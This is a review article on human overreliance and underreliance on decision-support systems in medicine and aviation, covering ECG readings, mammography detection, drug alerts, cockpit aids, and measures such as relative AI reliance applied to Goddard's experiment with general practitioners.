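# Overreliance on Decision-Support Systems in Medicine and Other High-Risk Work: Research Before Generative AI and Its Lessons

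## Decision-support systems and the errors they can cause

A decision-support system is software that gives a person advice, a warning or an interpretation but leaves the decision to them. Hospitals, airlines and power stations adopted such systems largely to reduce human error, and most of the time the output is correct. From the early 1990s, researchers in aviation, medicine and other high-risk work began to study what happens when a warning is false, an interpretation is wrong, or a fault develops without a warning. They found that people often act on wrong output and overlook problems that the software has not pointed out, even when contrary evidence is available to them. This is called overreliance, which means relying on a system more than is justified by its accuracy and the user's own ability to judge the case. Underreliance means rejecting or ignoring output when following it would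 have led to a better decision.

### Five kinds of system

Each system in this research did one job and produced one kind of output, such as a line of text, a mark on an image or a ranked list.

An electrocardiogram records the heart's electrical activity, and most modern machines add a computer's reading to the tracing for the doctor to confirm or correct. In *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019) collected computer readings from 31 health centres in southern Sweden in the first half of 2016. They selected those that reported atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter, two disturbances of heart rhythm that doctors often treat with anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots. Specialists reread the tracings of all 988 patients and found the computer wrong in 89, or 9%. It was wrong more often about flutter (27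 of 80 readings) than about fibrillation (62 of 908). In about half of the errors, the tracing showed nothing worse than extra heartbeats.

Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas on a medical image, and a radiologist decides whether each one needs a closer look. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, traced its spread in breast cancer screening in the United States. Regulators approved the software in 1998, but three years later radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurer for older people, raised its payment for the software's use in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms among Medicare patients. According to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, the regulators' rules require radiologists to read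 the image before they see the marks, and forbid them to dismiss their own finding because the software did not mark it.

Electronic prescribing software checks each new order against the patient's recorded allergies, other medicines, age and kidney function. If it detects a conflict, it shows an alert, and the doctor either changes the order or overrides the alert. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found that inpatient prescribing in two Saudi hospitals set off 323 alerts for every 100 medicines ordered.

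A doctor using Quick Medical Reference (QMR) or Iliad, two diagnostic programs for internal medicine, typed in a patient's findings and received a ranked list of possible diseases. In *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999) tested a version of Iliad that covered 920 diseases and estimated the probability of each, and a version of QMR that covered 623 and linked findings to diseases on five-point scales. *Performance of four computer based diagnostic systems* (1994) tested QMR, Iliad and two other programs on 105 difficult cases drawn from real patients. The proportion of correct diagnoses ranged from 0.52 to 0.71, but the programs also suggested about two diagnoses per case that a panel of experts found relevant and had not considered.

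Cockpit monitoring aids track the aircraft's systems and alert the crew when something needs attention. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a laboratory version. Eighty students flew simulated flights in which they kept a target centred with a joystick, followed their position on a map and watched a set of gauges. Half also had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and the map were always right.

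Drug alerts and cockpit warnings interrupt users during other work, whereas users must choose to open QMR or Iliad and type in a case. Electrocardiogram readings and mammography marks fall between the two, since they come with every case but do not stop the work. A pilot who hears no alarm can infer that nothing is wrong, an inference that users cannot draw from a program that runs only on request.

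### Counting a system's errors

A system that sorts cases into "problem" and "no problem" can signal a problem that does not exist (a false positive, or false alarm) or fail to signal one that does (a false negative, or miss). Sensitivity is the share of real problems that the system signals. Specificity is the share of problem-free cases in which it gives no signal. Reliability is the share of all cases in which its output is correct.

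In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots steer while an imperfect alert monitored for other aircraft on course to pass too close. Each condition had 80 aircraft, 46 of them real conflicts. They used two alert settings, the second of which needed less evidence to go off.

| | Neutral setting | More easily triggered setting |
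|---|---|---|
| Conflicts signalled | 36 | 42 |
| Conflicts missed | 10 | 4 |
| False alarms | 10 | 16 |
| Correct silences | 24 | 18 |
| Sensitivity | 36 of 46 (78%) | 42 of 46 (91%) |
| Specificity | 24 of 34 (71%) | 18 of 34 (53%) |
| Reliability | 60 of 80 (75%) | 60 of 80 (75%) |

Both settings are 75% reliable, but a pilot would experience them quite differently. Users therefore also need to know whether the errors are mostly false alarms or missed events, which a single reliability figure does not show.

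It also leaves out how common the problem is. More than half of the aircraft in this experiment were on a conflict course, but real emergencies are much rarer. Suppose that only 10 aircraft in 1,000 were on a conflict course and the alert kept the sensitivity and specificity of its neutral setting. It would then give about 8 true alarms and 291 false ones, so fewer than 3 alarms in 100 would be true. An alert that never sounded would be 99% reliable here. The share of alarms that are true is called the positive predictive value. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) point out that it can be very low even for a technically good system if the event is rare. In mammography, for example, Lehman and colleagues estimate that, on the most optimistic view, computer-aided detection finds one extra cancer per 1,000 women screened,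 and that the radiologist has to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find it.

### Commission and omission errors

The errors that matter here involve both the user and the system. In a commission error, the user acts on the system's wrong advice or false alarm. In an omission error, the user misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

The Swedish heart readings include medical examples of commission errors. Lindow and colleagues found the doctor's own interpretation in the records for 77 of the 89 wrong computer readings, and in 36 of those 77 cases the doctor had accepted the computer's diagnosis. Twelve patients started unnecessary anticoagulants, though no major bleeding was recorded among them. In nine cases the doctor asked a cardiologist, who corrected the diagnosis every time, so someone with enough skill could catch the error from the tracing. The failure was therefore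 partly a lack of expertise, which is a different problem from not checking the tracing.

The cockpit example is harder to explain by lack of knowledge. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported on trials in which a false engine fire message appeared on the crew's alerting display. Almost all the pilots shut the engine down. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

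Omission errors leave less evidence because the person fails to act. In Skitka's simulation, a student would make one by not pressing the button when a visible gauge moved into its red zone but the aid gave no message. The equivalent in mammography is a radiologist passing over a visible cancer that the software did not mark. Lehman and colleagues cite a large study in which radiologists were significantly less likely to judge certain visible lesions abnormal when the software had not marked them. A single missed cancer does not prove an omission error, since radiologists also miss cancers when they work without the software. Researchers have to compare people with and without the system on the same cases, as Skitka did by giving half the students no aid.

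### Compliance and reliance

Research on warnings uses a second pair of terms, compliance and reliance, to describe behaviour whether or not the system is right. Compliance means acting when the system signals. Reliance, in a narrow sense peculiar to this literature, means not acting when the system is silent. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) raised the distinction as a possibility, and Meyer (2004) set it out in full in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. The word "overreliance" covers both too much compliance, which produces commission errors, and too much reliance, which produces omission errors.

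False alarms should reduce compliance, the "cry-wolf" effect, while misses should reduce reliance, because users who have learned that the system can miss problems will go back to watching the raw information. Wickens and Colcombe found roughly this. When they made the alert more prone to false alarms, pilots complied less but steered better, presumably because they could ignore the traffic display until the alert came on. They concluded that it is worth accepting some extra false alarms to have fewer misses. Designers tend to make the same choice, since a missed emergency usually does more harm than a needless alarm.

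Later results are more mixed. Manzey and colleagues list several experiments in which false alarms reduced reliance as well as compliance. Researchers were still studying why misses and false alarms have different effects in 2026, when *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* reported an experiment with a simulated drone task that tried to separate how noticeable each error is from how much it damages trust. The evidence for the cry-wolf effect itself is stronger. In the experiments by Manzey and colleagues, when half or fewer of the alarms were true and participants could not check them, most participants did not respond to many of them. The effect was far smaller when participants could compare an alarm with other information.

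### What the systems achieve on average

The largest body of evidence concerns prompts inside electronic health records. Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020), in *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, pooled 108 studies with 122 controlled trials and 1.2 million patients. The prompts raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6). The median share in the control groups was about 39%, so a typical system raised it to about 45%, still less than half. The best quarter of trials reported gains of between 10 and 62 points, but Kwan and colleagues could not explain why those systems did so much better. In the 30 trials that measured how many patients reached a clinical target, such as controlled blood pressure, the median gain was only 0.3 points.

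The trials provide good evidence that prompts change what doctors do, but rather weak evidence that they improve patients' health. They also provide little evidence about overreliance, because they mostly measured whether doctors followed the system's recommendations. A doctor who followed a recommendation that was wrong for the patient was counted as a success.

Kwan and colleagues left out imaging software and specialised diagnostic programs, where the record is more mixed. Friedman and colleagues gave 216 doctors and final-year medical students nine hard cases each, first without and then with the diagnostic program QMR or Iliad. The correct diagnosis was on the participant's list in 39.5% of cases before the consultation and in 45.4% after it. This net gain included 232 cases in which the correct diagnosis appeared only after the consultation and 117 in which it disappeared. The latter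 are called negative consultations, because the user was right before seeing the advice and wrong afterwards. The study had no control group that looked at the cases twice without the software, so some of the changes in both directions may have had nothing to do with it.

Computer-aided detection brought no benefit on average. Lehman and colleagues compared about 496,000 mammograms read with the software and 130,000 read without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, specificity was 91.6% with it and 91.4% without, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Among the 107 radiologists who worked under both conditions, sensitivity was 83.3% with the software and 89.6% without it. This difference is consistent with omission errors, but it comes from a subgroup of an observational study, and Lehman and colleagues advise caution. In *Artificial intelligence,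 bias and clinical safety*, Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) judge that systems built on fixed rules have helped most with prescribing and guideline adherence and have struggled with the breadth of diagnosis, and the overall evidence agrees.

### Ignored advice and the split in the research

Aviation psychologists studied overreliance early because cockpit automation was already extensive and dependable. Flight computers planned routes, navigated, detected faults and flew the aircraft, and Skitka and her colleagues wanted to know whether equipment meant to remove human error was creating new kinds of it. In medicine, by contrast, fewer than 10% of US hospitals had electronic health records as late as 2008, according to Kwan and colleagues, and where doctors did have decision support, much of the worry was that they ignored it. Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision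 Support*, observed that most of the literature dealt with disuse of automation, and that work on automation bias had come mainly from aviation and driving. Automation bias is the use of a system's output as a shortcut in place of one's own search for information.

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of drug alerts and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. More recent rates are near the top of that range. At two Saudi hospitals, doctors overrode 95% of some 4.4 million alerts. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that doctors at another hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts, similar to the rate in many studies over the previous 20 years.

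Overriding an alert can be the right decision. Doctors most often explained that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before, and these can be good reasons. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, assessors judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. The share was at least 63% in every study of drug allergy alerts, but ranged from 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts. The criteria differed between studies, which accounts for some of the variation. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined primary care practices that had already screened out many unimportant interaction warnings. Doctors there accepted 40% of the alerts, and reviewers found 68.2% of a sample of overrides appropriate, even though the sample came from the doctors who overrode alerts most often. The remaining third exposed patients to risks such as sharp falls in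 blood pressure. Inappropriate overrides like these are true underreliance, and they cause harm. All five studies in Poly and colleagues' review that looked for adverse drug effects found more of them after inappropriate overrides.

Doctors dismiss most drug alerts, yet doctors in Sweden accepted nearly half of the wrong heart readings. A difference in predictive value probably explains much of this contrast. Of the Swedish readings that named atrial fibrillation or flutter, 91% were correct, whereas a large share of drug alerts concern combinations that the doctor has good reason to prescribe. Both groups of doctors may have responded sensibly to how often their system was right and still made the wrong decision when a reading was wrong or an alert was valid.

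## When following a system counts as overreliance

A doctor can accept a wrong computer reading without relying on the computer too much. If the computer reads heart tracings better than the doctor, accepting its readings leads to fewer mistakes than rejecting them. To call reliance excessive, researchers need a standard for the right amount, and they have not settled on one. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experimental papers on advice from AI systems and found three competing definitions of appropriate reliance.

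### Misuse, automation bias and complacency

Much of the vocabulary comes from aviation psychology in the 1990s. In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished the use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Use is the operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse and disuse are older names for overreliance and underreliance. Abuse is when designers or managers automate a task without enough regard for the people who will work with it. Abuse can lead to disuse. A hospital that switches on every available drug alert arguably commits abuse, and its doctors then learn to dismiss alerts, including valid ones.

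Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka named automation bias. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, quote the formal definition by Mosier and her colleagues, "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The term therefore describes a way of reaching a decision, which may or may not lead to an omission or commission error. A pilot who shuts down an engine because of a fire message, without checking the engine's instruments, shows the bias even if the engine is on fire. If the message is false and the pilot studies the instruments but misreads them, shutting down the healthy engine is an error but not automation bias.

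Experiments can rarely observe the mental shortcut itself. Goddard's glossary has separate entries for automation bias and "automation bias error", but her experiment, like most, counted the errors and inferred the bias from them.

Automation complacency concerns how people monitor automated systems. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had forty people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions. Participants noticed the routine's failures much less often when its reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between low and high. They did not have to accept or reject recommendations, so complacency can occur without advice to follow. It still overlaps with automation bias, because a person who has stopped watching the gauges is also unlikely to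 consult them before acting on an alarm. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) traces both to how users divide their attention.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, though people often use the words interchangeably. In 2004, John Lee and Katrina See defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues illustrate the difference between trust and reliance with a bank adviser in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023). A customer may distrust the adviser but still decide that the advice is the best option available, or trust the adviser in general but reject a particular recommendation.

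Researchers therefore have to measure reliance from people's decisions, since a questionnaire can measure only trust. In Goddard's experiment, general practitioners who said they generally trusted decision-support systems changed their prescriptions no more often than the others. Those with more trust in the particular program they had just used did make more changes. Four doctors called that program unreliable, yet each had changed between two and four prescriptions after seeing its advice, and two of them had replaced a correct prescription with a wrong one. A doctor who is unsure of their own answer may follow a program they doubt, so overreliance does not require excessive trust.

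### Good policies that produce errors

The simplest standard judges each case by its outcome. A user who follows wrong advice has overrelied, and one who rejects correct advice has underrelied. Raees and Papangelis call this the traditional view and found it in 10 of the 22 papers they reviewed. Experimenters can easily apply it afterwards because they know the right answers, but users have to decide without knowing them.

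Whether users could do better depends on the kind of error the system makes. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern that a person could recognise, from random ones. If all the errors are random, the best policy is to always follow whichever is more accurate, the system or the user. In their example, a person who is right 50% of the time should always follow a system that is right 99% of the time, and the one case in a hundred that goes wrong is no evidence of overreliance. If the errors are systematic, users can do better by judging each case. A doctor who knows that heart-reading software often mistakes extra heartbeats for atrial fibrillation, as it did in Sweden, can check for them when the software reports atrial fibrillation.

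Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the outcome standard can also lead to contradictory conclusions about the same data. In many experiments, people who receive advice from an AI system do better than people alone but worse than the system alone. They would have scored higher by following it more often, which suggests underreliance. But when researchers sort the errors, they often find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which the outcome standard counts as overreliance.

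Guo and colleagues propose to judge a person's behaviour over many cases against that of a rational decision-maker with the same information. They begin with the reliance level, which is the probability that the final decision matches the system's recommendation when the user's own answer differs from it:

reliance level = Pr(final decision = system's recommendation | system's recommendation ≠ user's own answer)

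The appropriate level of reliance is the one a rational decision-maker would choose to get the best expected result. Relying on the system more than this is overreliance, and relying on it less is underreliance. Cases where the user and the system agree do not count, because nobody can tell whether the user relied on the system or on their own judgment.

A user can also follow the system at the right rate but in the wrong cases. Suppose that a user and a system disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, that the system is right on 70 of them, and that the available information is enough to settle every question. The rational decision-maker would follow the system on those 70 questions and get all 100 right. The real user follows it on only 40, picked no better than at random. She gets 28 of those 40 right, and 18 of the 60 on which she keeps her own answer, for a total of 46. If she had followed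 the system on 40 questions where it was right, she would have scored 70. She therefore loses 30 correct answers by following the system too rarely and another 24 by following it on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues call the first reliance loss and the second discrimination loss, and express both as fractions of what the rational decision-maker gains over the better of the user and the system alone.

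The result changes if the user cannot tell from the available information who is right. Her best policy is then to follow the system on all 100 questions and accept 30 errors. The 12 times she accepted wrong advice count as overreliance under the outcome standard, but she relied too little if judged by her policy, because she did not always follow the system.

The two kinds of loss need different remedies. A user who underestimates the system may only need to know its accuracy, but one who cannot tell its good advice from its bad needs better information about each case or more reason to examine it. Guo and colleagues reanalysed three well-known experiments and found sources of loss that the original interpretations had not accounted for. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* warns that researchers often confuse how people rely on a system with how good their decisions are.

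### The right amount of checking

The rational decision-maker in this framework can only choose between two answers. Most users can also check the answers by looking at a gauge, rereading a tracing or asking a colleague, but checking takes time from other work. A complete standard therefore has to define how much checking is enough.

Earl Wiener asked in 1981 whether the word "complacency" was useful at all. Writing about monitoring in 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that calling behaviour complacent means "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the fault may lie in the system's design. Aerossurance's *Complacency* reproduces the passage. Investigators still use the word. According to Aerossurance, British rail investigators recorded "complacency and over familiarity" in 75% of the accidents and incidents involving track workers that they examined back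 to 2005.

Moray and Inagaki argue that a missed signal does not prove complacency. An operator with several tasks cannot watch everything at once, and should look less often at equipment that rarely fails. Suppose a fault stays visible for 10 seconds and, given the other tasks, the best plan is to glance at the gauge every 20 seconds. An operator who keeps to this plan will still miss half of the faults. To show complacency, an experimenter must work out the best rate of checking, record where the operator looks, and show that the operator checked less often than that rate. Checking more often than the best rate is also a mistake, because the other tasks suffer.

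This standard is demanding, and few experiments meet it. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes an attempt to do so for a simulated flight with one automated task. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention and finds the way with the lowest penalty. When it was applied to data from an earlier experiment, people working with constant, highly reliable automation had a higher penalty than necessary. This supports the charge of complacency better than a count of missed failures could. But the model also implied that the best rate of monitoring did not depend on the automation's reliability, which conflicts with the intuition that dependable equipment needs less watching. Any such verdict depends on the penalties the modeller assigns.

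Designers can also go wrong if they assume complacency without testing for it. Alberdi et al. (2009) give the example of an experienced radar operator who misses a target because the computer has not highlighted it, although he would have found it without the computer. People often attribute this to complacency. Alberdi et al. question that explanation, and a designer who accepts it may conclude that complacency is the main risk.

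Checking a single piece of advice is worthwhile if the chance of finding an error, multiplied by the harm this would prevent, outweighs the burden of checking. If cardiologists can generally spot a wrong computer reading of atrial fibrillation or flutter, a Swedish doctor who consulted one about every such reading would have found an error in about one out of eleven. Some of those errors would otherwise have started a patient on an unnecessary anticoagulant, so the consultations were probably worth the time. A doctor who reads tracings poorly may be right to prefer the computer's reading to their own and still rely on it too much by not asking anyone else.

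### Goddard's experiment with general practitioners

The outcome standard and the policy standard lead to different conclusions about Goddard's experiment, which she ran for her doctoral thesis at City University London. She wrote 20 short cases, ten of medium difficulty and ten hard, each with a diagnosis the doctor could assume was correct. The doctor typed a prescription and rated their confidence in it. A simulated decision-support program then recommended a treatment, and the doctor could change the prescription. The recommendation was correct for 14 cases and wrong for six, which the program selected at random from the two levels of difficulty. Participants were warned in the study information that some answers might be incorrect. Twenty-six British general practitioners completed all 20 cases, making 520 decisions, 364 with correct advice and 156 with wrong advice.

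| Before advice | After advice | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 235 | 45.2% |
| Wrong | Right | 68 | 13.1% |
| Right | Wrong | 27 | 5.2% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 190 | 36.5% |

The doctors were right in 262 cases (50.4%) before the advice and in 303 (58.3%) after it. In 27 cases, a doctor changed a right answer to a wrong one, which is called a negative consultation. Of the 26 doctors, 15 did this at least once. By the outcome standard, all 27 cases count as overreliance.

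By the same standard, the doctors also often relied on the program too little. They ended with 217 wrong prescriptions but had received wrong advice only 156 times, so in at least 61 cases their final prescription was wrong although the program had offered a correct one. Failing to use good advice did more damage in this experiment than accepting bad advice.

A doctor who had simply copied every recommendation would have been right 70% of the time, so the doctors followed the program too seldom unless they were good at recognising its mistakes. Goddard's table does not divide the cases by whether the advice was right, but the program assigned wrong advice at random, so we can estimate the split. Of the 258 cases in which the doctor was wrong at first, about 181 should have come with correct advice, and the doctors switched to the right answer in 68 of them, or 38%. Of the 262 cases in which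 the doctor was right at first, about 79 should have come with wrong advice, and the doctors switched to a wrong answer in 27 of them, or 34%. They accepted wrong advice almost as readily as correct advice. Goddard reached a similar conclusion from the 95 changes between right and wrong answers. Of these, 28.4% were from right to wrong, which is what one would expect from people who could not tell good advice from bad when 30% of it was wrong.

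Someone who always knew which of the two prescriptions to choose would have been right in about 443 cases, or 85%. The best achievable result was therefore between 70% and 85%, depending on how well a person could tell from the cases when the program was wrong. The doctors' results were well below that range.

This does not mean they should have copied everything. They did not know that the program was right 70% of the time, and could not have worked it out from 20 cases without being told the answers. The percentage of correct answers also counts all wrong prescriptions equally, although some were for drugs the patient should not take and others were merely poor choices. If most harmful errors came from following the program's wrong advice, copying everything could injure more patients even while increasing the number of correct prescriptions.

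The experiment was also small. Goddard had calculated that she needed 72 participants, but a mailing to 3,005 doctors produced only 23 visits to the study's website. She had to drop a planned comparison of doctors with and without time pressure. Her marking rules also raised the number of changes counted in both directions. If a doctor named the right drug without a dose and then added the program's wrong dose, she marked the first answer right and the second wrong. If the doctor added the correct dose, she marked the first answer wrong. These rules are defensible, since she wanted to know in which direction the advice moved people. Three experts who marked a sample of 20 answers reached 85% agreement, so the classification was reasonably consistent.

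### What each experimental design can show

Goddard used a before-and-after design, in which people answer, see the advice and can then change their answer. Psychologists who study advice between people call this a judge-advisor system. The main alternative is to compare people who work with the system to people who work without it, or to compare the same people under both conditions.

Only a before-and-after design can identify an individual negative consultation. If a doctor sees the case and the wrong advice together and then gives the wrong answer, nobody can know whether the advice caused the mistake, because the doctor might have made it anyway. Schemmer and colleagues also think it matters ethically whether the advice misled a competent person or the person could not have solved the case alone.

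Asking for a first answer probably also reduces the overreliance being studied, because it makes people examine the case before they see the advice, which most decision-support software does not require. The design is poorly suited to studying omission errors, which arise when people stop searching for problems, because asking first prompts people to search. Goddard's study, like the study of QMR and Iliad, had no group that reconsidered its answers without advice, so a second look alone may explain some of the changes.

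Comparing people with and without the system measures its whole effect, including any loss of attention, but only as an average over many decisions. In planning her experiment, Goddard pooled four sets of results from randomised trials and counted how often people gave the wrong answer that faulty advice recommended. People who saw the advice gave that answer in 231 of 427 cases (54%), and people who did not see it did so in 172 of 407 (42%). Without the control group, all 231 answers would have looked like overreliance. The comparison suggests that the advice caused a difference of about 12 percentage points. The figure is rough because she simply added up trials of different tasks, but it shows that much of the apparent overreliance can be ordinary human error.

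Most recent studies use the before-and-after design. Raees and Papangelis found it in 20 of their 22 papers, while four used a design that showed the advice together with the task (some papers used both). The newer measures of reliance require an answer given before the advice, so researchers who want to use them have little choice of design. Much of the recent evidence therefore probably understates overreliance in ordinary use.

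### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues proposed the most widely used of these newer measures in 2023. By the end of 2025, Schemmer's measures appeared in about half of the papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. They apply only when either the user's first answer or the system's advice is right, but not both, so the user's choice between the two determines whether the final answer is right.

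Relative AI reliance is the share of useful corrections that the user accepts:

relative AI reliance = wrong answers changed to correct advice ÷ (wrong answers changed to correct advice + wrong answers kept despite correct advice)

Relative self-reliance is the share of correct answers that survive wrong advice:

relative self-reliance = correct answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ (correct answers kept despite wrong advice + correct answers given up for wrong advice)

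Ideal reliance scores 100% on both measures. A user who always follows the system scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, and one who never follows it scores the reverse. If users can't tell good advice from bad, their two scores will add up to about 100%, however often they follow the system. The sum is therefore a quick test of whether users can tell the difference. On the estimates above, Goddard's doctors had a relative AI reliance of about 38% and a relative self-reliance of about 66%, which add up to 104%. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), physicians who answered skin-disease questions with a language model's help scored 64% and 65%, which add up to 129%, so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad.

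Other measures are less informative about errors. The switch fraction, one of several formulas that Campagner et al. (2026) set out, is the share of initial disagreements in which the user moves to the system's answer, whether or not that answer is right. The weight of advice, used for numerical judgements, is the distance the user moved divided by the distance between the user's first answer and the advice. A doctor who first proposes 10 milligrams, sees a recommendation of 20 and settles on 15 has given the advice a weight of 0.5, whether or not 15 was a better dose than 10.

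The same behaviour can look rare or common depending on the denominator. All the percentages in this table describe the 27 negative consultations in Goddard's experiment.

| Denominator | Rate | What the rate measures |
|---|---|---|
| All 520 decisions | 5.2% | How often consulting the program spoiled a decision |
| 262 decisions that were right at first | 10.3% | How often a correct decision was lost |
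| 156 decisions with wrong advice | 17.3% | How often wrong advice did damage |
| 117 changed decisions | 23.1% | How often a change was for the worse |
| 95 changes between right and wrong | 28.4% | The harmful share of changes that affected accuracy |
| About 79 decisions that were right at first and met wrong advice (estimate) | About 34% | How easily wrong advice overturned a correct decision |

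Goddard herself reports 5.2%, 17.3% and 28.4%. She describes all 156 pieces of wrong advice as opportunities for a negative consultation, in which a doctor switches from a right answer to a wrong one. But in about half of those cases the doctor was already wrong, so 17.3% understates how persuasive the wrong advice was.

A hospital that wants to know how much harm a program does in practice needs to count negative consultations as a share of all decisions. But that share depends on how often the program is wrong as well as on how users behave. If the program had been right 90% of the time and the doctors just as easily misled, they would have made about nine negative consultations, and the rate would have fallen from 5.2% to 1.7%. Researchers who want to compare users, or to test whether a remedy makes them more careful, should therefore use relative self-reliance or its complement, the 34%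 in the table. Goddard found rates of 6% to 11% of all cases in earlier medical studies but noted that those studies did not report how reliable their systems were, so readers cannot tell from these rates whether the doctors in one study were more easily misled than those in another.

But the more precise measures need more data. Each doctor in Goddard's experiment saw, on average, only about three cases in which the doctor was right and the program was wrong. That is far too few to identify which doctors are most at risk, even though the program gave wrong advice much more often than any hospital would accept.

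Both measures also leave out cases in which the user was already wrong before the system gave wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues exclude them because the final answer doesn't reveal whether the user relied on the system or on their own judgment. The traditional view counts them as overreliance if the wrong answer stands, which seems unfair to a user who would have made the same mistake alone. Neither approach is satisfactory in medicine, where a program's agreement may persuade a doctor to stop investigating or not to ask a colleague. In about 77 of Goddard's cases, the doctor and the system were probably both wrong, nearly three times the number of negative consultations. Her doctors' average confidence across all cases rose slightly after the advice, from 4.36 to 4.54 on a six-point scale, but they could not order a test or seek a second opinion in the experiment.

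## Following wrong advice

Goddard's experiment involved 26 doctors and one simulated program. Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt had already reviewed earlier research to find out how often wrong advice misleads people more generally. They searched five databases between September 2009 and January 2010, found 13,821 references and kept 74 studies of people working with decision support or other automation. About 30 dealt with healthcare and nearly as many with aviation. Most of the researchers were studying something else, usually whether a system improved performance, and reported the effects of its mistakes only incidentally. Few stated how often the system was wrong.

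Goddard judged only four of the 74 studies, all in healthcare, similar enough to pool. Across these four, 54% of decisions were wrong with faulty advice and 42% without it. Dividing the first share by the second gives a risk ratio of 1.28. Goddard gave more weight to the more precise studies and obtained 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44). By this estimate, wrong advice makes a wrong decision about 26% more likely.

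The same totals also give a rough estimate of how often the advice misled people. Without it, 58% of decisions were right, compared with 46% with it. If the advice never prevented a different mistake, it turned about one in five otherwise correct decisions into wrong ones. But the four studies differ considerably, and one did not test wrong advice.

### The four studies behind the estimate

Hillson, Connelly and Liu (1995), in *The Effects of Computer-assisted Electrocardiographic Interpretation on Physicians' Diagnostic Decisions*, gave 40 family physicians and general internists ten short case histories, each with a heart tracing. About half of the doctors also received the computer's report on the tracing. Those who did reached the correct diagnosis more often than the others, especially in two cases where the disease was uncommon and the report named it. They also spent a quarter less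 time on each tracing, a difference of 15 seconds.

Three of the ten reports were misleading, and Goddard lists the results for each. In the first case, 16 of the 21 doctors with the report made the error it suggested, compared with 8 of the 19 without it. The figures were 19 of 21 against 15 of 19 in the second case, and 20 of 21 against 17 of 19 in the third. Only the first difference was statistically significant. In the other two cases, most of the unaided doctors made the same error anyway, so the misleading reports could add few more. Because 70% of the unaided answers across the three cases were wrong, the study's risk ratio could not have exceeded 1.43 even if every doctor had followed every misleading report.

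*Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error* (Tsai et al., 2003) tested 30 internal medicine residents, qualified doctors in specialist training. They read electrocardiograms with and without a computer interpretation that was wrong on 12 of the 54 findings. The residents made 78 errors in 180 readings of those 12 findings without the computer and 93 in 180 with it, an increase that could be due to chance.

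The kind of error changed much more than the number of errors. According to Goddard's summary, residents agreed with the computer's mistake 34.6% of the time when they had not seen it and 67.7% of the time when they had. These percentages match 27 of the 78 errors and 63 of the 93. If Tsai and colleagues calculated them that way, residents who saw the computer's mistake made the same one 63 times instead of 27, while other mistakes fell from 51 to 30. Seeing the wrong interpretation led some residents to make the computer's error instead of one of their own. The pooled estimate counts every wrong reading alike, so it misses most of this effect.

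In Southern's *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009), 105 residents at teaching conferences heard a brief case and took a handout from a concealed stack. All the handouts showed the same ECG tracing, but some included a computer reading that wrongly reported acute ischaemia, a sudden shortage of blood to the heart muscle. The wrong reading had no significant effect on how the residents interpreted the tracing (P = 0.62), but it made them more likely to recommend revascularisation, a procedure to restore the heart's blood supply. Thirty per cent of those with the wrong reading recommended it, compared with 10% of the others. Even among residents who read the tracing as ischaemia, 54% recommended the procedure if the computer agreed and 25% if there was no computer reading.

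If residents had been asked only for an interpretation, the computer's wrong reading would have seemed harmless. Its agreement may have made them more confident in a diagnosis they had already reached, and so more willing to act on it. A count of negative consultations would miss this danger. However, a single tracing can't show how common the effect is.

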